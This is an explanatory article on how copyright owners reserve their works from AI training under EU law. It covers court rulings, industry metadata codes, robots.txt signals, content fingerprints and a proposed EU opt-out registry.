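The event model handles withdrawals better than a flag does. Suppose the novel's publisher reserves mining on 1 March 2026 and withdraws the reservation on 1 June 2027. Two dated events record this, so anyone can work out that a copy from December 2026 was made while the reservation was in force. The flag in a TDMRep file changes from 1 to 0 and keeps no record of the earlier value, so the developer's own log of what it found, and when, may be the only evidence. Late reservations are harder to deal with, because the directive does not address whether they apply to copies that a developer made earlier and still needs for mining.

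### When a reservation has legal effect

A complete record can still fail in court if the owner did not reserve the use "expressly" and in an "appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means. The most detailed judicial reading of these words came in a dispute between the photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes a free data set of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website so that software could check whether the caption matched the picture. The agency's terms, reproduced in CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, forbade visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site.

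Hamburg's Regional Court dismissed the claim in 2024 under the research exception, which no reservation can override. The judges also commented on the agency's terms, though this did not affect the result, and accounts of their comments differ. *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* reports that they suggested a reservation in ordinary language was machine-readable, because modern AI can work out its meaning, but took no final position. National Law Review reports more firmly that they considered the terms effective.

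On 10 December 2025 the city's Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). It held that the general mining exception applied as well as the research one, so this time the agency's terms mattered. The terms met the requirement that an opt-out be express. They did not mention text and data mining, but the judges read the ban on automated access as covering LAION's download. An owner therefore does not have to use the statute's own phrase, at least in Hamburg.

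The terms failed because of their form. *LAION Round 2*, Paul Keller's two-part commentary for Wolters Kluwer, translates the central passage, which requires that a machine be able to interpret the text, not just capture it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. The judges relied on the German legislature's stated aim that mining should be able to run automatically. They also judged the terms by the technology of the second half of 2021, before capable language models were widely available. Heise's *AI Training* adds that the user must prove that it complied with reservations, while the owner must supply them in machine-readable form.

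Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025, because software had become much better at reading. Owners can also argue from the text of the directive. Recital 18 requires machine-readable means for online content but lists "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" among them, so an owner can say that the legislators plainly had ordinary website terms in mind. A developer can reply that the recital covers only terms that a machine can process, since otherwise the word "machine-readable" would be redundant.

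LAION set too strict a standard when it argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without risk of error. No reader of legal terms, human or machine, meets that standard. González Otero makes a better objection to plain-language reservations in *AI and copyright*, an article for the law firm Garrigues. If a reservation depends on how a language model interprets a paragraph, neither side can verify afterwards whether the developer complied. Two developers could read the same clause, reach opposite conclusions and both have logs showing that they had checked it.

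National courts already disagree about what makes a reservation machine-readable. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required that automated systems be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban stated on a public web page of policies, which came close to treating anything online as machine-readable. Neither case involved AI training.

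Szpunar, the Advocate General in the Like Company case, has since taken a middle position. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a usual way to opt out, and thinks that a reservation in terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. This is compatible with the Hamburg test and makes the dispute a factual one about how often a crawler with a modern language model misreads a website's terms. Lawenda gives some indication of this: an automated scan of terms pages flagged 59 opt-outs, and a blind check confirmed 54. That rate is respectable for a survey, but one error in twelve may not count as "reliably" when a court has to decide on a particular photograph.

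The answer would change little for the web as a whole, since Lawenda estimates that only 0.005% to 0.092% of reachable sites, depending on the country, have opt-outs in their terms pages. It could matter a great deal to picture agencies, because one clause may cover a catalogue of millions of pictures.

The Hamburg ruling is not final. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. Days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to send the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, including the question of machine-readable opt-outs. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for their decision. Until a higher court rules otherwise, an owner who relies only on plain-language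 terms takes a risk that adding a line to robots.txt would mostly remove.

The European Commission may settle part of the matter sooner. It has consulted on a list of generally agreed protocols that providers of general-purpose models would have to follow under the AI Act. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) urged the Commission to avoid "flawed opt-outs" and support international standards. A list would not change what Article 4 means, but owners would know which formats to use.

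### A reservation that exists only in a trade database

Suppose the novel's publisher records its reservation only in the database that feeds retailers and libraries. The record may be express, since it can contain a code for mining or training. It is also machine-readable in the everyday sense, because computers constantly exchange such records.

If a sample chapter is on a public website, however, the reservation probably fails the Hamburg test. The crawler that fetches the chapter finds no flag and no link to the database, so no automated process can act on the reservation. The publisher would have a better case if it could show that the developer received the trade feed and ignored it, but the judges did not have to consider that situation.

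For a novel that nobody has put online, Recital 18 allows opt-outs by other means, including contracts and unilateral declarations, so a database entry could in principle be enough. The publisher would still have to persuade a court that a declaration visible only to the book trade was an "appropriate manner" of informing an AI company outside the trade.

Music has a similar problem. In a case that LG München I (2026) decided in July, a collecting society had reserved mining rights for its repertoire in the imprint, or legal notice, of its own website. A crawler that copies lyrics from another site has no reason to visit that page. In an earlier lawsuit against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the society GEMA also relied on its licensees, whom it requires to declare the reservation themselves. This puts the reservation next to the song if the licensees comply.

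Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission, proposes an EU registry of opt-outs alongside a common standard. The main objection to recording an opt-out in a database is that a crawler has no reason to look there. A registry that developers had to consult would remove that objection, but they would still need to recognise that a chapter in their corpus comes from a novel in the registry.

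## The codes in use and the uses they name

An opt-out works only if its writer and the developer who reads it mean the same thing by "training". The indecs dictionary had no term for training, and there is still no term that every industry uses. Book publishers, record companies, picture agencies and web engineers each have their own codes, and a developer may find several of them on one work.

### Books

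An ONIX record describes one product, such as the e-book edition of the translated novel. It can list usage constraints, each pairing a code for an act with a code for its status. The acts in *ONIX Code Lists Issue 63, October 2023* (2023) include printing an extract, lending the book and having software read it aloud. Code 11 is text and data mining, which the list defines as using the product's content to extract information through automated computer analysis. Status 01 permits an act and status 03 prohibits it.

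A publisher opts out by combining code 11 with code 03. According to the notes to the list, 03 here means "prohibited to the full extent allowed by law", or expressly reserved, because some countries allow mining even if the owner objects. This solves a problem that the indecs records had, since the publisher does not have to describe each country's law.

BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023) reported that EDItEUR, which maintains the lists, published advice in December 2023 on recording an EU opt-out. But code 11 as it stood that autumn did not mention training. It covered training only if training is a kind of mining, which the Court of Justice may leave undecided.

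In 2026 EDItEUR added codes for two uses that a publisher might welcome even after opting out. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 73 released* gives their wording. Code 13 covers AI that helps a customer choose a book, and code 14 covers AI that helps a buyer read one, for instance by answering questions about a character from earlier in the book. Both apply where the owner has prohibited or reserved mining. The AI must be a private instance that the reseller controls or, for code 14 only, be built into the product itself.

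The novel's publisher could therefore reserve mining in general and still permit a reading assistant:

```
<EpubUsageConstraint>
  <EpubUsageType>11</EpubUsageType>
  <EpubUsageStatus>03</EpubUsageStatus>
</EpubUsageConstraint>
<EpubUsageConstraint>
  <EpubUsageType>14</EpubUsageType>
  <EpubUsageStatus>01</EpubUsageStatus>
</EpubUsageConstraint>
```

EDItEUR added similar codes to the list of price constraints, so a publisher can also attach the permission to one price and not another.

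Both new codes let the reseller use the text to "train or enable" the assistant, whether that means adjusting a model's weights on the novel or showing the novel to a finished model when a reader asks a question. They distinguish uses by who controls the system and who benefits from it. A publisher probably cares more about that than about the engineering, but every code written for the web distinguishes uses on some other basis.

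The new codes also partly settle whether a reservation covers a book's jacket image and description. Publishers send these to retailers, perhaps with a sample chapter, and retailers put them online, where crawlers find them long before they find the book itself. In the 2023 wording, code 11 covered "the content of the product", which does not obviously include a separate marketing image. Codes 13 and 14 expressly cover the product's metadata and supporting resources. Because these codes are exceptions to a reservation, they make most sense if the reservation can cover those materials too. A cautious publisher would still put a signal on the jacket image itself. The reservation cannot cover everything in the record, however, because copyright does not protect facts such as a page count or an ISBN.

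### Music

When a record company delivers a recording to a streaming service, it sends a DDEX message that can include a flag showing whether the recording may be used to train AI. Separate DDEX fields, which are easy to confuse with this flag, record whether AI helped make the music.

The two companies already have a contract, so in indecs terms the flag belongs to an agreement, and a "no" is a true prohibition. The flag works poorly as an opt-out, because a developer that copied the recording from a video site never received the message. DDEX has planned a separate message for reserving rights, which an owner could send without delivering any music. That would be close to the one-sided reservation event described earlier, but the message would reach only the companies that had arranged to receive it.

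The flag also applies to the recording, not the song, so even with a record company's "yes", a developer may still need permission from the composers' publisher.

### Images

Photographers can write their terms inside the picture file. In 2023 the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, added to its photo metadata a data-mining field from the PLUS Coalition, which standardises picture licences. Kneschke's photograph therefore could not have had this field when LAION downloaded it in 2021.

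The field has set values that let a photographer allow mining, prohibit it altogether, prohibit only AI training, prohibit only the training of generative AI, or prohibit everything except indexing by search engines. Other values refer the reader to terms elsewhere in the file or at a link, and one leaves permission unspecified. This gives more choice than ONIX, where code 11 does not distinguish between a search index and a chatbot. However, the field applies to only one kind of file, so a newspaper could use it for the photographs in an article but would need another code for the text.

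### A common vocabulary for the web

In 2025 Open Future, a European think tank, proposed that everyone use one set of terms, arranged as nested categories. The largest is text and data mining, which includes AI training, which in turn includes generative AI training. An owner who refuses one category also refuses everything inside it, unless they state a different preference for an inner category. A medical publisher could refuse generative AI training but still let researchers train software that recognises tumours.

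Paul Keller, who wrote the commentary on the Hamburg case, took these ideas from Open Future to the IETF's AI Preferences working group. The group's vocabulary has shrunk as its members have argued. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, July 2025) defined AI training as processing data to identify statistical trends "in order to produce an AI system", which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The IETF draft of that month had five categories: automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search. The next version dropped AI use, according to its IETF contents list.

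The April 2026 version is Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026). According to the blogger astral100, only two categories remained by that spring. One was producing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), which covered both training and fine-tuning. The other was search, meaning an application that sends users back to the source.

Cooper reports that the group revised both definitions again after meeting in late August, and that they are now mostly settled. The group still disagrees about how to define what a finished model does with a page, which members have called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding" at different times. Settling this definition may be more valuable, because a newspaper that refuses training can still lose readers to a chatbot that fetches this morning's article and summarises it. Search companies have reason to worry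 about a definition that would cover ordinary search results, which also summarise pages.

The group's own proposal is to attach these terms to a website with a new line in robots.txt. In the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a "Content-Usage" rule gives an optional path followed by a preference, and astral100's example, `train-ai=n`, refuses training. Existing crawlers do not recognise the line. *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by the website-analysis company Lumar, which tracks such formats, reported in August 2026 that the draft had lapsed and was used only in its developers' own demonstrations. IETF drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so a lapse does not mean that the group has abandoned the idea.

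### The `__usage_ai-training` group

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a shortcut in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each starts with the name of a crawler on a "User-Agent" line, followed by "Allow" and "Disallow" lines for parts of the site. Kelley's proposal puts the name of a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go. The novel's publisher could write:

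```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /catalogue/
```

The publisher uses the `__usage_ai-training` group, which does not name a real crawler, to state that it does not want anything on the site except the catalogue used for AI training. Where two lines conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies, as it already does in robots.txt. The proposal's main practical advantage is that it adds no new kind of line, because Google's software discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

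If a file has no such group, the site has expressed no preference about training. The catch-all group, `User-Agent: *`, does not count as one, so a site that tells every crawler to stay away has still not refused training under this signal. Kelley observes that the same is true of every robots.txt file published so far. The default is sensible, because many people wrote those files to reduce the load on a server or to hide duplicate pages.

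"Disallow" now has two meanings. Under a crawler's name it means "do not fetch this page", but under `__usage_ai-training` it means the page may be fetched but not used for training. An owner who also wants to keep a crawler out still has to name it or block it at the server.

Kelley's draft is intended for the standards track, but it has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, and Cooper puts individual submissions at more than 1,000 a year. The working group has not adopted Kelley's draft, and Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, found that this was still the case on 28 November. Cooper argues that adoption by the four largest providers could make the signal a standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

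The proposal takes its definition of AI training from the group's vocabulary but leaves out the vocabulary's definition of search, even though its backers include Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the whole web search market. Cooper considers the omission a missed chance to let a site declare "search yes, training no" in one place.

It is less clear whether a "preference" counts as a reservation under Article 4, since an owner can prefer something without reserving a right to it. The Hamburg judges accepted a ban on automated access as express enough, and a line that refuses training by name is more specific. Google has linked the signal to the EU's Code of Practice, which treats robots.txt as a primary way for publishers to express machine-readable preferences.

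### How four companies will read it

As of early December 2026, none of the four companies had said it was already acting on the signal. Each had promised to do so, on different dates and with different effects.

**Google** plans to start in early 2027, according to its documentation, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. If a site refuses training through the shared group and does not mention Google-Extended, Google will treat it as having refused Google-Extended too, according to the company's explanation in Schwartz (2026), *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Google-Extended is an older name that sites can use in robots.txt to control both the training of future Gemini models and "grounding", in which Gemini's apps and Google's cloud service draw on a retrieved page to answer a question. A site that refuses only training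 this way will therefore also disappear from those answers.

The site can reverse this by expressly allowing Google-Extended, but that permission covers training too. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to allow one use without the other. Google-Extended did not keep a site out of the AI summaries in Google's search results, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, but Google has since added a switch for this in Search Console, its service for website owners. OSnews quotes Google's assurance that it will not use the switch to rank sites elsewhere in search.

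**Microsoft** will honour the signal from 1 February 2027. Grounding has its own setting, which defaults to "allow", so a site can refuse training and still appear in Copilot's answers. A middle value lets Microsoft's own products use a page but excludes the grounding service it sells to other companies. A training preference set for a single page overrides the one in robots.txt.

**OpenAI** expects to implement the signal "in the coming months". Its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes its subject as "foundational generative AI training", which may be narrower than "AI training" as the IETF group defines it. OpenAI's existing controls will continue to apply, including rules for GPTBot, its training crawler. OpenAI has not explained what happens if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training in the shared group.

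**Anthropic** has given no date. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that the company had already started implementing support.

Microsoft's plans also show how a code's meaning can change after people have used it. *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026) describes a tag that asks search engines not to offer the public a stored copy of a web page. Bing later began to treat the tag as a refusal of AI training and of use in Copilot. As a result, a webmaster who added it years ago to hide old versions of a price list refused AI training without ever considering it.

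On 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop reading the tag in this way, and sites that relied on it to refuse AI will have to replace it. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) lists a temporary setting that will be available to these sites from 15 December 2026 until 30 September 2027. Sasson warns that once Microsoft finds one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all the other pages, so a publisher who converts ten pages out of a thousand leaves the other 990 unprotected.

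### Four hard cases

The table gives the most natural reading of each code for three uses of a work. Several entries are open to argument.

| Code | Attached to | Act it names | Grounding an answer | Fine-tuning | Search ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONIX 11 (2023 wording) | A book product | Automated analysis to extract information | Covered | Covered, if training is mining | Covered |
| ONIX 13 and 14 | A book product | Training or enabling a private assistant for buyers or readers | Covered, if private | Covered, if private | Only within a private shopping assistant |
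| DDEX flag | A delivered recording | AI training | Not covered | Depends on the contract | Not covered |
| IPTC/PLUS field | An image file | Data mining, with narrower options | Covered only by the broad prohibitions | Covered by a ban on AI training | Owner can exempt indexing |
| IETF vocabulary (spring 2026) | Any digital file | Producing a foundation model; search | No agreed term | Covered | Separate category |
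| `__usage_ai-training` | Paths on a website | AI training, as the IETF group defines it | Not covered, except at Google | Probably covered | Not covered |

Grounding does not change a model's weights, so a rule about training does not apply to it. Read literally, code 11 covers grounding, because the software analyses the text automatically to extract information. But a reservation can only remove a permission that the law gives. If the mining exception never permitted a chatbot to reproduce parts of an article in its answer, the owner's objection to that reproduction rests on ordinary copyright, not on the code.

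Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of works, often to give it a style or a specialism. Technically it is training, and the IETF drafters included it by name. The difficulty is that someone other than the model's developer may do it. Suppose a marketing agency uploads the translated novel to a cloud service to make a model write in the translator's style. OpenAI's phrase "foundational generative AI training" does not obviously cover a customer's job on OpenAI's servers, and the service may never have visited the publisher's website to read its robots.txt.

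The focus on foundation models leaves another gap. The translator may fear a specialised machine-translation system more than a chatbot. If that system is too narrow to count as a foundation model, a refusal under the spring 2026 wording would not have covered it, though one under the broader July 2025 definition would have.

For search ranking, the risk is that the code covers too much. Search engines have used trained models to order their results for years, so a ban on "processing data to produce an AI system" would have stopped them from learning from a site that wanted to be found. Code 11 has the same problem. Read literally, a "prohibited" setting forbids a bookshop to build a full-text index of the book, which few publishers can intend. Retailers presumably ignore this reading. A code that everyone reads more narrowly than its definition is a poor basis for a lawsuit over an AI model,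 because the developer will question whether anyone meant the other parts of the definition.

None of these codes has a term for training on another model's outputs. Suppose one company trains a model on the novel under a licence, and the model generates ten thousand short stories. A second company then trains its own model on the stories, which are separate files that don't carry the publisher's reservation. In the indecs model, each story would be a new creation. To connect it to the novel, somebody would have to record a transforming event with the novel as an input, but nobody can say with confidence which of millions of training works contributed to which story.

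A developer could also use this deliberately by retrieving a page that refuses training but allows grounding, having a model paraphrase it, and training on the paraphrase. The July 2025 definition would probably have covered this, because the developer processes the page in order to produce an AI system, even if a second model does the rewriting. Whether a rule covers it depends on whether the rule applies to the developer's purpose or only to the file used in training. The page's owner would struggle to find out either the purpose or what was in the file.

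### Translating one code into another

A book distributor that wants to protect its publishers' sample chapters online might convert its ONIX records into web signals. The pair 11 and 03, which refuses all mining, becomes a "Disallow" under `__usage_ai-training`. That signal is accurate, because a publisher who refuses all mining also refuses training, but it omits the refusal of every other kind of mining. Converting web signals into ONIX can produce a false record, because a newspaper that refuses only training would appear to have refused all automated analysis, including indexing.

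A statement about a broad act generally also applies to the narrower acts within it, but the reverse is not true. This causes problems for the indecs practice of falling back on a more general term. If software that does not recognise "training" falls back on "mining", a licence to train becomes a licence to mine for any purpose, and a refusal to allow training becomes a refusal of all mining. The MPEG-21 dictionary had a similar difficulty with "modify". A careful converter would leave the field empty and pass on the original wording, which is safe but leaves a statement that software cannot act on.

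Code 14 has no counterpart on the web. It permits a company to train an assistant for people who bought the book, on a system the company controls, but the distributor has to reduce that to yes or no. The distributor will presumably choose no, which will turn away a company that wanted to offer exactly what the publisher permits. The policy file in TDMRep could hold such terms in principle, because the owner can attach conditions to an offer, but only if both sides agree on a term for a private assistant.

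The codes also resolve conflicts differently. Under TDMRep, a 0 inside an e-book overrides a bookseller's site-wide reservation, and mining is allowed. In the IETF group's design, as astral100 describes it, the most restrictive preference applies, so the same two statements would forbid training. Converting both signals accurately from one system to the other would therefore reverse the outcome.

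Time can have the same effect. The shared group in robots.txt has no date or version number, and its meaning depends on a definition that the IETF working group is still editing. If the working group later excludes specialised models or includes grounding, the meaning of every existing line will change. A developer who reads an archived copy in 2029 will know what the publisher wrote, but will need other evidence of what "training" meant at the time.

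## Tying the record to every copy of a work

*Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* (Keller, 2024) lists three parts of an opt-out besides a vocabulary for uses: a way to identify the works, an infrastructure that carries the message, and an agreed effect once a developer has received it. The translated novel has an ISBN, but a crawler finds files and web pages that contain some or all of the novel's words, often without the ISBN, and the developer has to get from one of those copies to the publisher's record.

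Suppose four copies of the English text exist. A retailer sells the e-book. A newspaper has published a 2,000-word excerpt on its website, with permission. A reader has quoted fifty words in a post on a book forum. Someone has converted the e-book to plain text and added it to a pirate collection.

The signals that might cover these copies fall into two groups. A location-based signal attaches a reservation to a web address or domain, like a rule in robots.txt. A work-based signal attaches it to the work or file itself, through an identifier, an embedded field or a fingerprint, which is a code that software computes from the content. (Keller's term is "unit-based".)

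| Signal | Retailer's e-book | Newspaper excerpt | Forum quotation | Pirated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's own robots.txt | No | No | No | No |
| Robots.txt of the site that hosts the copy | Shop pages only, if the retailer agrees | If the newspaper agrees | If the forum agrees | No |
| Flag inside the e-book file | Yes | No | No | No, lost in conversion |
| ONIX record | Reaches the retailer, not a crawler | No | No | No |
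| Fingerprint of the whole novel, in a registry | Yes | No | No | Usually |

### Signals attached to a place

Location-based signals take little work to set up. A site owner writes one file, which the crawler reads before fetching anything else, and nobody has to build a database. A line in that file also covers pages that the site has not yet published. Keller thinks this suits text that first appears online, such as news, because labelling each article separately is impractical when the articles keep changing.

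However, only the person who controls a domain can set its signal, and that person may not own the works on it. The novel's publisher could license the newspaper on the condition that it sets a robots.txt rule. W3C's working notes on TDMRep suggest passing reservations to distributors through ONIX, which they call a great tool "when used". But the publisher has no contract with the forum or the pirate. According to *A Thousand Times No*, the transcript of a conference panel (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), American copyright owners complained to the US Copyright Office that they do not control every site where their works appear.

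A crawler that obeys a picture agency's robots.txt can still collect a link to a photograph on the agency's server from a blog that displays it, and the picture ends up in a data set. A developer may also train on a crawl that is a year old, so Spawning, a company that makes opt-out tools, designed its ai.txt file so that developers check it again when they train.

### Fields inside the file

Whoever makes a file can embed a work-based signal in it before distributing it. STM, the trade association for academic publishers, gives this high priority in its *Guidelines on using STM content for Text and Data Mining* (2025). A publisher might reserve mining rights across its whole website, because even the page around an open-access article contains the publisher's own material, and set the reservation flag to 0 in the article's PDF to leave the article free to mine. In an EPUB, a publisher can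 set the flag for each chapter. The library with the scanned Victorian novel could then reserve the new introduction on the editor's behalf and leave the rest unreserved, without splitting the file.

Embedded fields, however, are easily lost. When the newspaper pastes its excerpt into a web page, the e-book's fields are not copied with it. Platforms that compress images to save space often drop the fields, which Wham, writing for the technology industry, calls routine. Copyright owners told the Copyright Office much the same thing, and since the two sides agree on little else, it is probably true. Wham gives no rate, and it must vary a good deal between platforms. Developers also lose fields when their extraction software keeps only the text of a PDF.

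A digital signature can reveal that somebody has altered a field, but it can't prevent them from deleting it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed "manifests", which are records inside a media file of which camera or program made it and how people edited it. The signature covers a digest of the content, so verification fails if somebody moves the manifest to a different picture. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) extends this with statements from creators, including whether they allow data mining or AI training.

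Wham objects that a camera's signature proves where a picture came from but not who owns the copyright, which may have passed to an agency. This is correct and applies to every signal in the table. Wham also argues that embedded metadata invites fraud because anyone can alter it. That is a fair criticism of a bare TDMRep flag or a photo field, but less so of a signed manifest, where alterations can be detected. The privacy objection is more serious. C2PA left out personal identity after human rights groups warned of the danger to journalists and dissidents, and an opt-out that names the owner puts some of that information back.

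CAWG's protocol and TDMRep are among seven candidates for the European Commission's planned list of agreed opt-out protocols under the AI Act. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) covers the first meeting, on 2 June. Wham reports that the participants disagreed and that the Commission postponed the second meeting. Wham also complains that the Commission left out technology trade associations.

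C2PA has a partial remedy for stripped manifests. The signer can keep a copy of the manifest in an online store and find it again from a watermark or fingerprint of the picture. But this works only if somebody runs the store and the developer consults it.

### How a fingerprint works

The leading open fingerprint for this purpose is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which became the standard ISO 24138 in 2024. Anyone with the file can compute the code, without applying to a registrar for a number. It consists of several shorter codes. As Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains, these cover the title and other descriptive metadata, the meaning, the content, the raw data of the file, and the integrity of the exact copy. The last of them changes completely if one byte changes. The content code matters most for opt-outs, and for a text the software computes it like this:

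1. It extracts the words and removes spaces, punctuation, accents and capitals, so an EPUB and a PDF of the same book produce nearly the same string of letters.
2. It slides a window of thirteen characters along the string, one character at a time. A novel of 100,000 words yields roughly half a million overlapping fragments.
3. It turns each fragment into a number, scrambles the numbers in 64 fixed ways, and keeps the smallest result from each scrambling.
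4. It keeps the last binary digit of each of the 64 results. Those 64 bits are the code.

To compare two texts, the software counts the bits that differ. J is the number of fragments that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in either. For each scrambling, the smallest result comes from a shared fragment with probability J, in which case the two bits agree. Otherwise they agree half the time by chance. The expected number of differing bits is therefore 32 × (1 − J), which is 0 for identical texts and 32 for texts that share no fragments.

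The pirated text has the same words as the e-book, so its code should be the same or very close. Even a sloppy scan of the paperback would match. If the software misread one character in a hundred, each error would change thirteen fragments. About 88% of the fragments would stay the same, J would be 0.78, and the two codes would differ by about seven bits.

The excerpt's 2,000 words are 2% of the novel, so J is 0.02 and the expected difference is 31.4 bits, too close to the 32 expected for unrelated texts to tell them apart. A match is even less likely for the forum quotation. Software can find short passages by searching for their exact words, but only if it has the text of the novel. According to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the Commission's proposed registry would not be "a repository of digital assets", so it would not hold that text.

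Translations share almost no thirteen-letter fragments with their originals. The code for meaning might one day link a translation to its original, but the 2024 standard only reserves a place for that code and does not specify how to compute it.

For images, the software shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records the broad pattern of light and dark. This pattern survives resizing, compression and a change of file format. Trimming a thin strip from the edge changes it little, but a tight crop around one face shifts the whole pattern, so Wolters Kluwer is too generous in including cropping among the changes it survives. Mirroring the image reverses the pattern.

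A tolerant threshold also produces false matches. Suppose a developer accepts up to ten differing bits. If the bits of unrelated texts are effectively random, two of them will match this closely about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking a billion documents against a registry of 6.5 million works would then produce about 65 million chance matches. The standard allows codes of up to 256 bits, and at that length chance matches almost disappear. Longer codes don't help match an excerpt to its novel, because the two texts are mostly different.

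### What the code identifies

Under the indecs principle of unique identification, an identifier should refer to one entity, and the level of that entity determines which copies a reservation covers. An ISBN identifies a manifestation, so a reservation recorded only against the e-book's ISBN does not cover the paperback, which has a different ISBN, or the pirated text, which has none.

A DOI can identify any object, including an abstract one, so the Commission's study, as quoted by Out-Law News, is too narrow in saying that ISBNs and DOIs both identify manifestations. The study also overstates what ISCC can do when it says the code allows identification of the work. ISCC groups files with nearly the same words, whatever their format, but leaves out the audiobook, whose content is sound. Similarly, a fingerprint of a music recording does not match another singer's version of the song, though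 the composer has rights in both.

The failure to cover translations is partly desirable. Rust and Bide require a record to identify a translation separately if its rights differ, and a reservation by the London publisher should not cover the Polish original or a German edition. But if somebody machine-translates the English text into Spanish and posts the result, the publisher's reservation will not cover that version either.

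The publisher can cover the newspaper excerpt by applying the principle of functional granularity. It knows which 2,000 words it licensed, so it can register them as a separate creation with their own code. If the newspaper adds a 300-word introduction, J is 0.87 and the codes differ by about four bits, so the page still matches. The publisher cannot do this for the forum excerpt, because the reader chose the words.

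The scanned Victorian book shows the limits of this approach. Suppose the new introduction makes up 3% of the volume. If the editor's publisher registers the whole volume, its code will differ by about one bit from that of the Victorian text alone, so developers will also discard every free copy of the public-domain novel. If the publisher registers only the introduction, a developer who computes one code for the whole volume will find no match. The reservation then works only if developers split books into chapters in the same places as the publisher.

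### The case for a public registry

A fingerprint identifies a text but can't record a reservation, so somebody has to keep a list that connects fingerprints to opt-outs. Under TDM·AI, a protocol from the company Liccium, the owner computes the ISCC of a file, writes and signs a declaration that reserves or permits particular uses, and publishes it in a registry. A developer computes the ISCC of each file in the corpus and looks it up in the registry. In indecs terms, such a declaration records a reservation event with its agent and date, both of which the TDMRep flag lacks.

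Wolters Kluwer's commentator sees the main advantage of fingerprints as their ability to link an opt-out to copies the owner no longer controls. A registry also lets owners change their minds, because updating one entry changes the recorded choice for every copy, while a flag inside a sold e-book is fixed. Photographers without websites and authors whose books have no ISBN could use it too. *Copyright Data AI Licensing* argues more broadly that requiring owners to supply descriptive and ownership data when they opt out, and pooling it in a central European repository, could help people who want licences.

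The developer has to obtain a copy before computing its code, so a company can learn from the registry that it should not use a work only after copying it. EU law has an exception for some transient copies, and Keller notes that it may apply even where the owner has reserved mining, but it is doubtful that the exception would cover a billion files held for checking. Article 4 covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, so the publisher should not need a reservation for the pirated text. The developer would still learn from a match what the file is.

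The publishers' association STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* objects that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. Keller, who favours a registry, expects most of the expense to come from verifying claims, resolving conflicts and keeping the system secure after the software is finished. He also pointed out in 2024 that nobody had tested ISCC on collections of billions of works. When the UK government consulted on an opt-out and considered a "do not train" registry, respondents said that the time needed to opt out work by work would overwhelm individuals and small firms.

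The legal objection comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under Article 5(2), the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights abroad "shall not be subject to any formality". A Japanese novelist therefore has copyright in Europe without registering there. If European developers could train on every work missing from the registry, the novelist would have to register to control that use.

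Supporters answer that copyright would still arise automatically, and that the registry would be one of several ways to state the reservation that Article 4 already requires. The European Commission listed avoiding any circumvention of Berne among the aims of its study. The supporters' answer would weaken if developers came to check only the registry, because they would then miss reservations made only in website terms. The deeper objection is that Article 4 makes owners act to keep a right even without a registry, and a voluntary registry would not fix that problem or make it much worse.

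### The Commission's study and what followed

According to the Publications Office of the EU's *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), the Commission awarded the contract for a feasibility study in April 2025. It published the result in July 2026. The researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. They found existing opt-out methods fragmented and often ineffective, and concluded that an EU-level registry built on fingerprints was feasible and could be useful.

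Their design keeps ISBNs and other sector identifiers as the authority where they exist and uses ISCC to fill the gaps. Owners could enter works one at a time on a form or in bulk from an industry database. Developers would send codes to the registry automatically and learn which ones carry an opt-out. A second check would screen out whole websites before a crawler visits them, much as robots.txt does, which partly answers the complaint that developers copy works before checking whether they may. The registry would neither sell licences nor decide who owns a work. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study recommended a pilot first, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

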